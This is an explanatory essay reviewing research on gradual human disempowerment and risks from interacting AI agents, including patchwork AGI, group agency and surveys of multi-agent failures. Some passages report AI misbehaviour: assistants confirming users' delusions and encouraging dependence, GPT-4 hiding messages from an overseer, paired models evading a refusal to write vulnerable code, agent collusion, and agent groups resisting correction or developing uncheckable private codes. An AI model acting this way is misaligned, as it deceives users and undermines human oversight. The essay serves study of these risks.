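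Culture has needed people to create ideas and pass them on. This has limited how harmful a successful idea can be, since a belief that kills everyone who holds it soon dies out. But AI systems can write songs and news, recommend them to people, and keep lonely people company. They can also pass ideas to one another. Ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems or hold people's attention, even if they do people no good.

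The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it has to listen to them because they might refuse to cooperate. An official can leak a document, and a soldier can decline to fire on a crowd. A government that taxes AI companies, employs AI officials and relies on automated police has less to fear from its citizens. Some oil states are roughly similar, because their rulers live on oil money and need little from their people. A state that relied on AI might still hold elections, but its government would have fewer reasons to care about the result.

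Kulveit and colleagues think that losing control of one system will probably weaken people's control of others. People could vote for laws that protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. They may then get laws that favour further automation, which brings in more money to spend on politics. A public that relies on AI for news and friendship may see less wrong with this. The final stage would be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which could leave people unable to secure even the basic means of survival.

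Critch's argument explains why each company automates, and *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why the rest of society might not stop it. Neither argument assumes that any AI system wants power. *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends less than Critch's argument on AI systems being misaligned, because software that faithfully serves a company or a ministry can still make workers or citizens unnecessary to it.

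The weakest step in the argument is the claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Governments in many countries spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly do no paid work, and pensioners keep this support partly because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. These cases suggest that people's rights can outlast, at least for a while, the state's dependence on them that helped create those rights. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, and pensioners rely on younger voters who expect to grow old themselves. No existing state has tried to do without human labour altogether, so history can't settle the question.

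### Whether people would push back

In August 2026, Jedlička (2026) made a more sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios depict a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He describes the public in both as "comparatively passive", but doesn't claim that either scenario rules out all resistance.

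His main point is that although each loss makes the next one more likely in both scenarios, societies also have feedback that works in the other direction. If layoffs make people angry and the anger leads to a law against layoffs, the process slows down. Jedlička expects people to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as farm workers did when they broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

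He also doubts that the whole world would follow a single path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and under different rules. People may even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when the expectation of very advanced AI causes enough upheaval to change how AI develops.

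*Gradual Disempowerment* already contains part of an answer. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and reply that the pressures on each system spill over into the others. As people lose economic power, the state and the culture they would use to defend themselves therefore weaken too. As Jedlička himself notes, Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution.

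His historical examples can support either side. The machine-breakers resisted, but he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, and the machines stayed. Workers gained more from later strikes and votes, which succeeded partly because employers and governments needed the workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to lose that kind of leverage. Differences between countries may not help much either if a cautious country has to compete with a reckless one, as in Critch's version with the lax regulators. They would help more if a bloc of cautious countries were large enough to set its own terms.

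The timing of resistance probably matters more than whether it happens. A general strike is a serious threat while people still run the power stations, but much less of one afterwards. Jedlička makes a good case that there will be conflict in the early years, while people still have this leverage, which makes a smooth, uniform decline less likely. He doesn't show that the people resisting would win. They might also face human opponents, since he expects people who earn their living from AI to form a bloc to defend it. He grants that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that gradual decline might continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it.

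### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether AI already weakens individual people's judgement. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the study.

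In this study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. An assistant that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot creates severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. The potential for inauthentic value judgements is severe when users systematically leave moral judgements to the assistant, and the potential for acting against their own values is severe when they let it make many of their decisions in different parts of life.

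AI models, not people, read the 1.5 million conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That test is lenient, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

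Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. For an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 of them. About one conversation in 300 involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute personal crisis.

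Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

In a smaller number of cases, the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and others sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't come back to say so.

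The trend analysis used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the high-risk subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, so the trend doesn't establish that the assistant was doing more harm.

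Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with disempowering potential. Ratings were also above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret. This looks like a small version of Critch's process, since a company that trains its assistant on user approval may select for answers that encourage dependence, even if nobody there wants dependent users.

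Sharma and colleagues tested whether this selection happens using a preference model, a program that scores answers to guide an assistant's training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers didn't substantially change the proportion of disempowering ones. So the preference model didn't favor disempowering answers as strongly as raw user ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably score them lower either.

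All of this concerns individuals, so it bears only indirectly on the claim about society. A person can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while losing their job and their political influence. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of what they measured. They suggest one connection. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous AI agents. If the people in these teams give up their own judgement and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work will reflect human values less and less.

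The study has no data on whether such teams win. Its figures give this connection little support so far, because disempowering potential was concentrated in private life and was rare in software development, where people use AI for work the most. A direct test of the claim about society would have to track the sources of people's leverage, such as the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from them, and check whether companies and governments give people less attention as those shares fall.

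## Whether a group of limited agents can act as one and dominate

Competition may lead people to give AI agents more and more work, but that doesn't explain how narrow agents could run anything. A program that only reads company accounts can't plan an economy, and neither can a million copies of it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind offer an explanation, which they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one AI system that can do any task people routinely do. The hypothesis is that this range of abilities might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

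A group of limited agents could be very capable and still harmless. To dominate people, it would also need power over them that they can't check, and some philosophers think the group itself would have to be an agent.

### How narrow agents could add up to general intelligence

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that a group of agents can produce, although no member could do so alone. Agent A takes the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, calculates the trends, and Agent A writes the summary.

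The main reason to divide work among specialized agents is cost. Suppose a general-purpose model charges $1 to extract the figures from a filing, and a specialist charges 10 cents. The specialist is cheaper overall if finding it, briefing it and checking its work costs less than 90 cents. Shared protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent lower that cost by giving agents a standard way to find skills and tools and to pass work along. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

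Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the work and assigns the parts, so this small group has a central controller. But Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could also arise without one. An agent that lacked a skill could look it up in a directory, ask another agent for help or buy the skill in a market. The agent it hired could do the same, and nobody would need to see the whole chain. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026 may be an example.

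People could also work inside such a group without running it. If the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs, such as visiting a warehouse, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

A developer can test a single system before releasing it, but a patchwork has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest several signs to watch for:

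- The group routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general.
- New partnerships between agents produce new kinds of ability at a growing rate.
- Some agents settle into a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information, which might become a lasting "intelligence core".

These signs would be hard to use. The four agents with the financial report already solve a task that none of them can solve alone, so almost everything depends on how many fields are enough, and the paper doesn't specify a number. A busy cluster might also just be a popular payment service. Tomašev and colleagues accept that there may be no clear moment of arrival, so they would track trends as well as thresholds.

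The case for the hypothesis has also changed since they made it. They pointed out that individual models had gaps, and that most couldn't yet handle software tasks that take a person three hours. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, mentions a case where AI helped move a 500,000-line codebase to a new programming language in under two weeks. A generalist with fewer gaps has less need for other agents' skills, so the hypothesis now depends more on price.

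Genewein and colleagues also observe that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial. The specialists may all be one general model with different instructions, and the group often gains more from working in parallel than from dividing the work by skill. This weakens the hypothesis as a description of current systems, but it isn't very reassuring, because an agent that is narrow only because of its instructions could do much more if it stopped following them.

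*Position* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a system that divides problems among agents with different strengths can beat a single model. Its argument starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learner can be best at every conceivable task. But those tasks include endless meaningless ones, so the theorem doesn't stop one model from being good at everything people need. The economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) similarly shows how a team with complementary skills can outperform each of its members. In practice, however, the paper reports that OpenAI researchers found that agents trained in groups readily fall into working separately instead of dividing the labour.

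The hypothesis is plausible but far from established. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a successful group could quickly outcompete the rest of the market and use its resources to resist correction, and they propose market safeguards against this. They assume that the group would act as a unit, but in an earlier version of the same idea it would not.

### Drexler's hopeful version

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many AI systems each do a bounded task, such as translating a book or designing a machine part. Together they cover every task, including the development of new services. Drexler meant "comprehensive" to match the "general" in AGI: the services could do anything for people that a single superintelligent agent could.

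He thought this was mostly good news. A translation program, however clever, has no use for extra money or for staying on after it finishes the sentence. Asimov's Machines protected themselves because their goal extended indefinitely, but a system that only has to finish a task on time and within budget doesn't have that reason to protect itself.

A set of services also gives people choices that a single agent doesn't. Someone who wants a bridge can get a design from one system and ask a rival to find its faults. The two systems would have to collude to deceive the customer. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion difficult: there are many systems, a single defector can expose the plot, the systems have different histories and aims, they can't observe one another's actions, and each problem arises only once. If a plot needed all 20 critics, and each had an independent 90% chance of joining,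 the chance that all would join is about 12%.

Drexler has since restated this view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in January. He compares the services to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where some teams made plans, others carried them out and others looked for problems, and nobody understood the whole project. In his framework, AI systems propose and criticise plans and humans choose between them. People can trust the result because of how the work is organised, even if they don't trust every component.

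The 12% figure assumes the critics fail independently. If they are copies of one model, it could go back up to 90%. Tomašev and colleagues list shared base models among the things that help agents coordinate, so sharing a model may weaken a patchwork's internal checks while making it more effective. Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistakes, so critics can fail together without colluding.

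A larger problem is that agents can do harm without colluding, as the correlated hiring screens did. Drexler's argument is strong against collusion but much weaker against side effects that add up.

Drexler expected harmful interactions between the services to be routine, and he wanted more research on whether connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He noted that the world economy already tends to acquire resources and improve its technology. He called such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and argued that they don't give the economy a will.

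In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make a related case for building groups of deliberately limited agents. An office assistant, for example, shouldn't let a single agent read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders, because a malicious page could then instruct it to leak the files. Splitting these powers among three agents helps only if the connections between them are also limited, because if the agents can pass one another anything, the group still has all three powers. Hyland and colleagues similarly warn that if the orchestrator coordinating the agents needs unrestricted access to everything, it recreates the single powerful system at a higher level.

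### When a group counts as an agent

The most influential account of group agents comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, connects it with AI and gives three conditions for being an agent:

1. It has states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work like goals.
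3. It can act on these states to pursue its goals.

A company can meet all three conditions. It has sales forecasts and a profit target, and it signs contracts to reach that target. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street don't meet the conditions. Workers on strike are a harder case because they share an aim and act together, but List argues that joint action alone doesn't create a new agent, so the agents are still the individual strikers.

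None of the conditions requires consciousness. List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI that runs on people and rules instead of electronics. In a group of AI agents, each member would run on electronics, and rules or habits would connect the members.

Chin and colleagues conceded that attributing goals to a diffuse group is subjective. List sets a stricter standard, under which we have a provisional reason to believe a group is an agent if we can't make sense of its behaviour without treating it as one. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit. The hiring screens fail this test, because each screen's scoring explains whom it rejects, and a group goal of keeping people out of work would explain nothing more. The financial report is less clear, but Agent A's instructions probably explain everything the other agents do. A better candidate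 would be a group with no coordinator that kept a shared record of what it had learned, replaced members that failed and changed its methods when a plan stopped working.

Not everyone accepts that groups can be agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, which is based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research. A sceptic could say that a group's opinion is only shorthand for its members' opinions. List and Pettit's best reply is the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting.

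### A loan that most of the agents would refuse

Suppose a bank uses three agents to decide on loans. It lends only if the applicant earns enough (P) and the house is worth enough (Q). The agents judge one application as follows.

| | P: earns enough | Q: house worth enough | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Refuse |
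| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Although each agent is consistent, the majority decisions are inconsistent because they accept both conditions and still refuse the loan. The group could not tell the applicant which condition she had failed.

The bank can avoid the contradiction by having the agents vote only on the conditions and approving the loan if every condition passes. The group then approves a loan that two of the three agents would refuse. With a third condition, the group can approve a loan that all three would refuse. This happens if each agent accepts a different two of the three conditions, because every condition then passes by two votes to one.

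List and Pettit proved that no voting method can always answer every question consistently if it lets members hold any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. A group that wants consistent judgements has to give up one of these features, usually by letting its answers to some questions determine its answers to others. In extreme cases, List notes, the group can then hold a view that none of its members shares.

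The dilemma is not rare. If each of the three agents' judgements on each condition were a coin flip, there would be 64 equally likely combinations. The group would approve the loan in 16 of them, and in 6 of those, most of the agents would individually refuse it.

In larger groups, it can be almost certain that the group will approve a loan most of its members would refuse. Suppose 1,000 agents each have an independent 60% chance of accepting each condition. About 600 accept P and about 600 accept Q, so the group approves the loan. But only about 360 accept both, so about 640 would refuse it. An auditor who gave complete applications to the agents one at a time would expect the group to refuse.

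The group may still be right. If both conditions hold and each agent has a 60% chance of recognising each one, most agents would get the loan wrong, but voting on the conditions separately gives the right answer. The group's decision can differ from the one most members would reach, which makes it hard to predict from them but also allows the group to be wiser than they are.

The dilemma can also arise in groups that are not agents, such as strangers who vote on three separate questions in a referendum and then go home. To be an agent, a group must also retain its judgements and act on them, for instance by treating the next applicant consistently. But the dilemma is still a counterexample to the sceptic's claim that a group's view is always just what most of its members think.

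The gap between a group and its members also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 and killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) proposes holding certain organised groups responsible as groups, in addition to their members.

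List looks for human responsibility for AI systems among the people who knowingly operated, authorised or designed them. In a patchwork without an orchestrator, each user might have authorised only one agent, and nobody would have designed the group. Even if everybody had been careful, people could suffer serious harm for which nobody was fully responsible.

### Whether domination needs a dominator

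"Republican" philosophers, named after an old tradition of political thought and not the American party, centre their work on domination as unchecked power. Pettit, the best known of them, insists in *Republicanism* (1997) that only an agent can dominate, which includes a company or other organised group but not a mere system or network. Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) likewise treats domination as a relationship between persons or groups. On this view, laws, customs and the distribution of property matter because they give some agents power over others, but they don't dominate anyone themselves.

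The distinction matters because republicans object to dependence on somebody else's will. A farmer may have to flatter a landlord who could evict him. A drought could also ruin him, but he doesn't have to flatter it because it has no will.

Other philosophers think this leaves out much of what makes people unfree. A worker without savings can leave any particular employer, but she has to work for one of them. No employer runs the labour market, yet employers as a group can offer terms that she can't refuse. In "The Capitalist Cage" (2021), Nicholas Vrousalis describes structural domination as a relation between dominators, the people they dominate, and "regulators", which are the roles or norms that keep the arrangement in place. His account still requires dominators, but nobody has to be in command. William Clare Roberts goes further in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reading Marx as saying that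 the market itself is an impersonal power that dominates everyone who depends on it, including employers.

These views give different answers about the ten employers whose agents all reject the same people. On Pettit's view, the ten screening agents don't together form a single agent, so the group can't dominate anyone. Each employer is an agent, but it has little power over a stranger who can apply elsewhere. Pettit's view therefore implies that nobody dominates the applicants, even those whom all ten firms reject.

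Pettit could still object that the screens expose people to domination by somebody else. An applicant with only one offer can't risk annoying the employer who made it, and one with no offers may have to depend on a relative or a welfare office. This harm is real, but it seems to be only part of the problem, because the rejected applicant was also complaining about the ten rejections.

Vrousalis's account can describe the rejections more directly, since the employers would be the dominators and the screens would be part of what keeps them in power. But this works only while employers have power to uphold. By the end of Critch's Production Web, even the boards have lost control of their companies. If the companies aren't agents either, nobody is left to be the dominator, and the situation counts as domination only on an account like Roberts's.

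If a patchwork AGI meets List's three conditions, the dispute disappears, because the group would then be an agent and Pettit, who helped to develop the theory of group agents, could agree that it dominates people. Domination would then depend on how the machines are organised. For example, the same applicants might fail the same screens in two cities. In the first city, the agents have formed a group that aims to exclude them, while in the second the screens' results merely happen to coincide. On Pettit's view, the applicants are dominated only in the first city, although their lives are identical in both and they can't tell which city they are in.

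Pettit replies, reasonably, that an agent responds to resistance. Suppose the rejected applicants discover ten small firms that don't use screening software. Screens that merely agree would leave this escape route open, but a group that wanted to exclude the applicants would try to close it, and an opponent that adapts is worse to live with than an obstacle. The route might close in the second city too, though, because the software's vendor would try to sell its product to the ten firms. Markets also produce old results in new ways, and Drexler, who denies that economies have a will, accepts that there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents.

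The structural view has the opposite problem, because almost any constraint can count as domination under it. Its defenders need to exclude natural constraints such as winter, and can reasonably do so by limiting domination to lasting arrangements that people made and could change, but can't contest individually. English spelling still nearly meets that definition. Defenders therefore also have to say how much an arrangement must restrict people's lives, and the hiring screens restrict them much more than spelling does.

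The structural view seems more accurate for limited AI agents, since people can lose the power to run their own lives whether or not the group that takes it has beliefs and goals. Pettit's distinction still matters for what those people can do about it. If an agent dominates them, they can demand that it give reasons, obey a court or surrender some of its power. Job applicants can't negotiate with ten unconnected screening systems, so they would need somebody to keep another route to a job open, such as an employer who still reads applications.

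## Surveys of the risks from interacting agents

A group of agents can harm people without being an agent itself. Since 2025, researchers have published several catalogues of ways interacting AI agents could go wrong. Most entries are accidents, crashes and attacks, and only a few concern lasting power over people.

### Three ways to fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues risks from interacting AI agents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. The report has 44 authors and grew out of discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Its 13 case studies are three historical events, seven published results and three experiments that the team ran because it could find neither a suitable event nor a published result.

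Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate and whether the agents had the same goal. One type, miscoordination, happens when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. In one of their experiments, a language model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian ones had to make way for an ambulance. American drivers should pull over to the right and Indian drivers to the left, and the two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training blocked it in 2 of 40.

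Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals end up with a result that could have been better for one of them and worse for none. This includes wars, but also much smaller problems, such as an AI assistant booking a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

Agents collude when they cooperate even though people want them to compete or check one another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 hid messages to another model in ordinary-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

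These definitions depend on how the agents' goals relate to one another, so people outside the group appear mainly as victims of collusion. For example, the employers whose hiring screens all reject the same applicants would count as a case of conflict if they all ended up with worse staff, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, but not because some applicants can't get a job anywhere. Hammond and colleagues recognise that small unfairnesses can add up when many systems judge the same person, but they discuss this separately, under ethics.

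### What makes these failures more likely

The catalogue also describes seven risk factors, which can cause trouble whatever the agents' goals are:

- Information asymmetries mean that one agent knows something another doesn't. A trading agent that learned by maximising its profit, for example, began to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders.
- Network effects let a small error or change spread through a whole group. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
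- Selection pressures favour some traits over others. In an experiment where each generation of agents could inherit successful strategies, groups based on Claude kept cooperating, while groups based on GPT-4 cooperated less over time.
- Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep reacting to one another, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash.
- Commitment problems work in both directions. Agents that can't make believable promises miss good deals, but agents that can make them can also make threats that nobody is able to call off. The Soviet Union built its "Dead Hand" system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated.
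- Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that its members lack. Moderation bots on a social network might systematically shift users' political views, for example, although each bot only filters content or tries to increase engagement.
- Multi-agent security covers attacks that use several agents or target the links between them. Jones and colleagues combined a capable model that refused harmful tasks with a weaker model that didn't. Together the models produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either one alone.

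Emergent agency matters most for collective control, but it has the weakest evidence. Hammond and colleagues say their chapter on it is the only one without a case study, and they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. They did know of a swarm of simple robots that builds large structures without central coordination, as termites do, but it poses no obvious danger.

A summary table in the catalogue does link emergent agency to two case studies, on pricing software at German petrol stations and the attack that combined two models. But elsewhere Hammond and colleagues describe the attack as an accumulation of abilities, which they distinguish from emergence. In the remaining case, the pricing software may have learned to keep prices high but showed no sign of wider goals. All of this predates the 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents.

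### Diagrams of runaway feedback

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin look for failures that could damage a large part of society. They draw nine risks from simple examples and earlier research, then present two long scenarios, one about an electricity grid and the other about a welfare system. Each scenario starts with behavior that AI agents have shown in experiments and describes what might follow if similar agents helped to run an institution.

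They also invented a diagram language called Agentology. Its symbols distinguish predictable programs, less predictable AI systems and people. Different lines show whether one agent informs another, converses with it, or coordinates with it through their surroundings, as drivers do at a traffic light. A second kind of diagram shows the order of events, with dashed arrows where a later event affects an earlier one.

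These arrows matter because Darius and colleagues classify emergence by its feedback, using Jochen Fromm's scheme. In type I, the parts affect the whole but the whole doesn't affect the parts, as in a mechanical clock. Type II adds feedback from the whole to its parts, which can steady the system or make it run out of control. Type III has many feedback loops, some of which amplify changes while others dampen them. Type IV produces entirely new kinds of system, such as life or culture. Darius and colleagues leave it out because they know of no example among AI agents.

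Language models that learn from the web show how feedback can have good or bad effects. If people correct the models' false statements before the next round of training, the web can keep its quality. If programs collect the text unchecked, each generation of models may learn to repeat the mistakes of the last, and both the web and the models get worse.

A diagram can show that a loop exists, but not how strong it is. In the grid scenario, a good weather forecast leads trading agents to buy electricity, which raises the price and attracts more buyers. Suppose the price first rises by 1 cent. If each increase causes another half as large, the total increase is 2 cents. If each is nine-tenths as large as the last, the total is 10 cents. If each is larger than the last, the price rises without limit unless something breaks the loop.

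Darius and colleagues describe declining information quality, echo chambers and concentrations of power. Larooij and Törnberg built a small social network with only AI agents and no recommendation algorithm, and the agents still formed opposing camps. Experiments with naming games suggest that a small minority of agents can change a whole group's conventions. But this is power over other agents, and it becomes power over people only if the group already controls something people need, such as electricity.

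### From a private code to a blackout

In the grid scenario, homes with solar panels and batteries both buy and sell electricity. AI agents run the appliances, trade the power and help the control centres balance supply and demand. The most serious chain of events has seven stages:

1. Agents throughout the grid each manage a local task, such as forecasting demand or charging a battery.
2. They develop a compact code of their own, because communication is costly and the code helps them coordinate.
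3. Engineers can't read the code, so they struggle to tell normal messages from a fault or an attack.
4. The agents coordinate well in familiar conditions, but even a small disturbance can disrupt the code they depend on.
5. An attacker learns the code and sends false signals.
6. The agents stop cooperating, or start to serve the attacker's goals.
7. Parts of the grid fail one after another, and the blackout shuts down hospitals, transport and communications.

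Darius and colleagues cite research for the individual stages. For example, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that cut communication between agents in a power grid by 30–40% without making the voltage less stable. A 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 households, but it did not require AI agents in the grid to use a private language. No study shows all the stages happening in sequence.

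The scenario also gives no probabilities for the six steps between its seven stages, so it is equally consistent with very different risks of a blackout. If each stage has a 90% chance of leading to the next, a grid at the first stage has about a 53% chance of reaching a blackout. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is under 2%.

Even if everything happened as described, the blackout would be an accident rather than collective control, because the agents would have no power over anyone once the lights came back on. The fourth stage is more worrying in this respect, because the grid still works and nobody has a reason to complain. If engineers can no longer understand or replace the agents' coordination, people depend on coordination they can't check.

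The welfare scenario comes closer to collective control. Agents act for public authorities and for citizens, and one of them starts to discriminate by proxy, which means using a seemingly neutral fact in place of a protected one. For example, it might treat a claimant's postcode as a sign of fraud when the postcode mostly reflects ethnicity. Other agents pick up the bad rating and a consensus forms, creating a social ranking that nobody designed and that claimants can hardly contest. Some people lose support they are entitled to, and trust in the state declines.

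This is similar to the correlated hiring screens but could be worse, because the agents also learn from one another's judgements. A claimant who wins an appeal against one decision may still have a bad reputation with every other agent. As far as Darius and colleagues know, no welfare system uses interacting agents yet. They extrapolate from simpler software, such as SyRI, a Dutch system that they consider a prime example of algorithmic discrimination.

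### Why nobody controls the whole

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines an easier case, in which one organisation controls all the agents. Australia's Gradient Institute produced the report with government support. One example is a company where a personnel agent processes new employees, an IT agent gives them computer access and a finance agent sets up their pay.

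They describe six ways such a group can fail. One agent's mistake can spread to the others, or a message can get lost or misunderstood. Agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input. Agents can also agree with one another's errors instead of checking them, or make false assumptions about what another agent knows. Finally, each agent can meet its own target in a way that makes the whole company worse off.

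All six can happen even if every agent is safe when it works alone. But none involves lasting control over people, partly because Reid and colleagues chose to focus on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones. The company can also change or switch off any agent, at least while it still has staff who can do the work.

The same institute's follow-up for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), covers agents that meet across organisations. It distinguishes between settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and the open internet, where agents meet with no central authority.

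Suppose a shop's purchasing agent, a supplier's sales agent and a haulage company's booking agent get into a loop and keep ordering goods that nobody wants. The shop can inspect its own agent and switch it off, but it can't inspect the supplier's agent, which may be doing the same thing with a hundred other shops. The supplier could stop its agent but is making money from the orders. The haulage company sees only an increase in bookings. Each company fully controls its own agent, but no single company has the information, authority and motive to deal with the whole problem.

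If all three traded in one marketplace, its operator might be able to see the pattern and suspend the agents. On the open internet, there may be no operator. Each company would have to persuade the others to act, and might not know who they are.

Chin and colleagues distinguish between people losing control of a group of agents and the agents gaining power over people. The three companies have lost control of their orders, but their agents haven't gained power over them. Reid and colleagues mention some possibilities that would go further, such as populations of agents that copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or gain collective abilities that nobody authorised. Reversing these would be much harder than cancelling some orders.

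According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, has much more on agents than the first edition. It finds that failures by agents are especially risky because people have fewer chances to step in, and that interactions between agents add risks. The report reflects a broad consensus that these risks exist, but it doesn't establish that agents could take lasting control.

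### How many of the risks concern control

The overview by Hammond and colleagues lists 33 specific risks under their failure modes and risk factors. They divide roughly as follows:

| Kind of risk | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, crashes and failures to cooperate, or traits and abilities that could lead to harm | 20 | Incompatible driving rules, spreading errors, feedback loops |
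| Attacks, threats and deception | 10 | Extortion, hidden messages, attacks by swarms of agents |
| Lasting influence or control over people | 3 | Collusion on prices, AI systems that become more central than anyone intended, harmful goals that emerge in a group |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, correlated failures among similar models are in the top row, but they can also shut people out for years, as the hiring screens show. Moving them would raise the number in the bottom row to four. Of those four, emergent goals come closest to control that people can't take back, because Hammond and colleagues count power-seeking and self-preservation as emergent goals.

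The other catalogues also list few risks that clearly involve lasting influence over people. Darius and colleagues identify 13 risks before they turn to welfare, and only echo chambers and price collusion are of this kind. The Gradient Institute's six failure modes for a single organisation include none.

The count of three out of 33 doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from lasting control. Hammond and colleagues list six security risks and only two kinds of emergent agency, but they could have divided either subject differently. They also deliberately chose concrete examples that are smaller in scale than the catastrophes in some earlier work. And a catalogue that relies on incidents and experiments will tend to miss lasting control, because a slow loss of power may never produce an incident.

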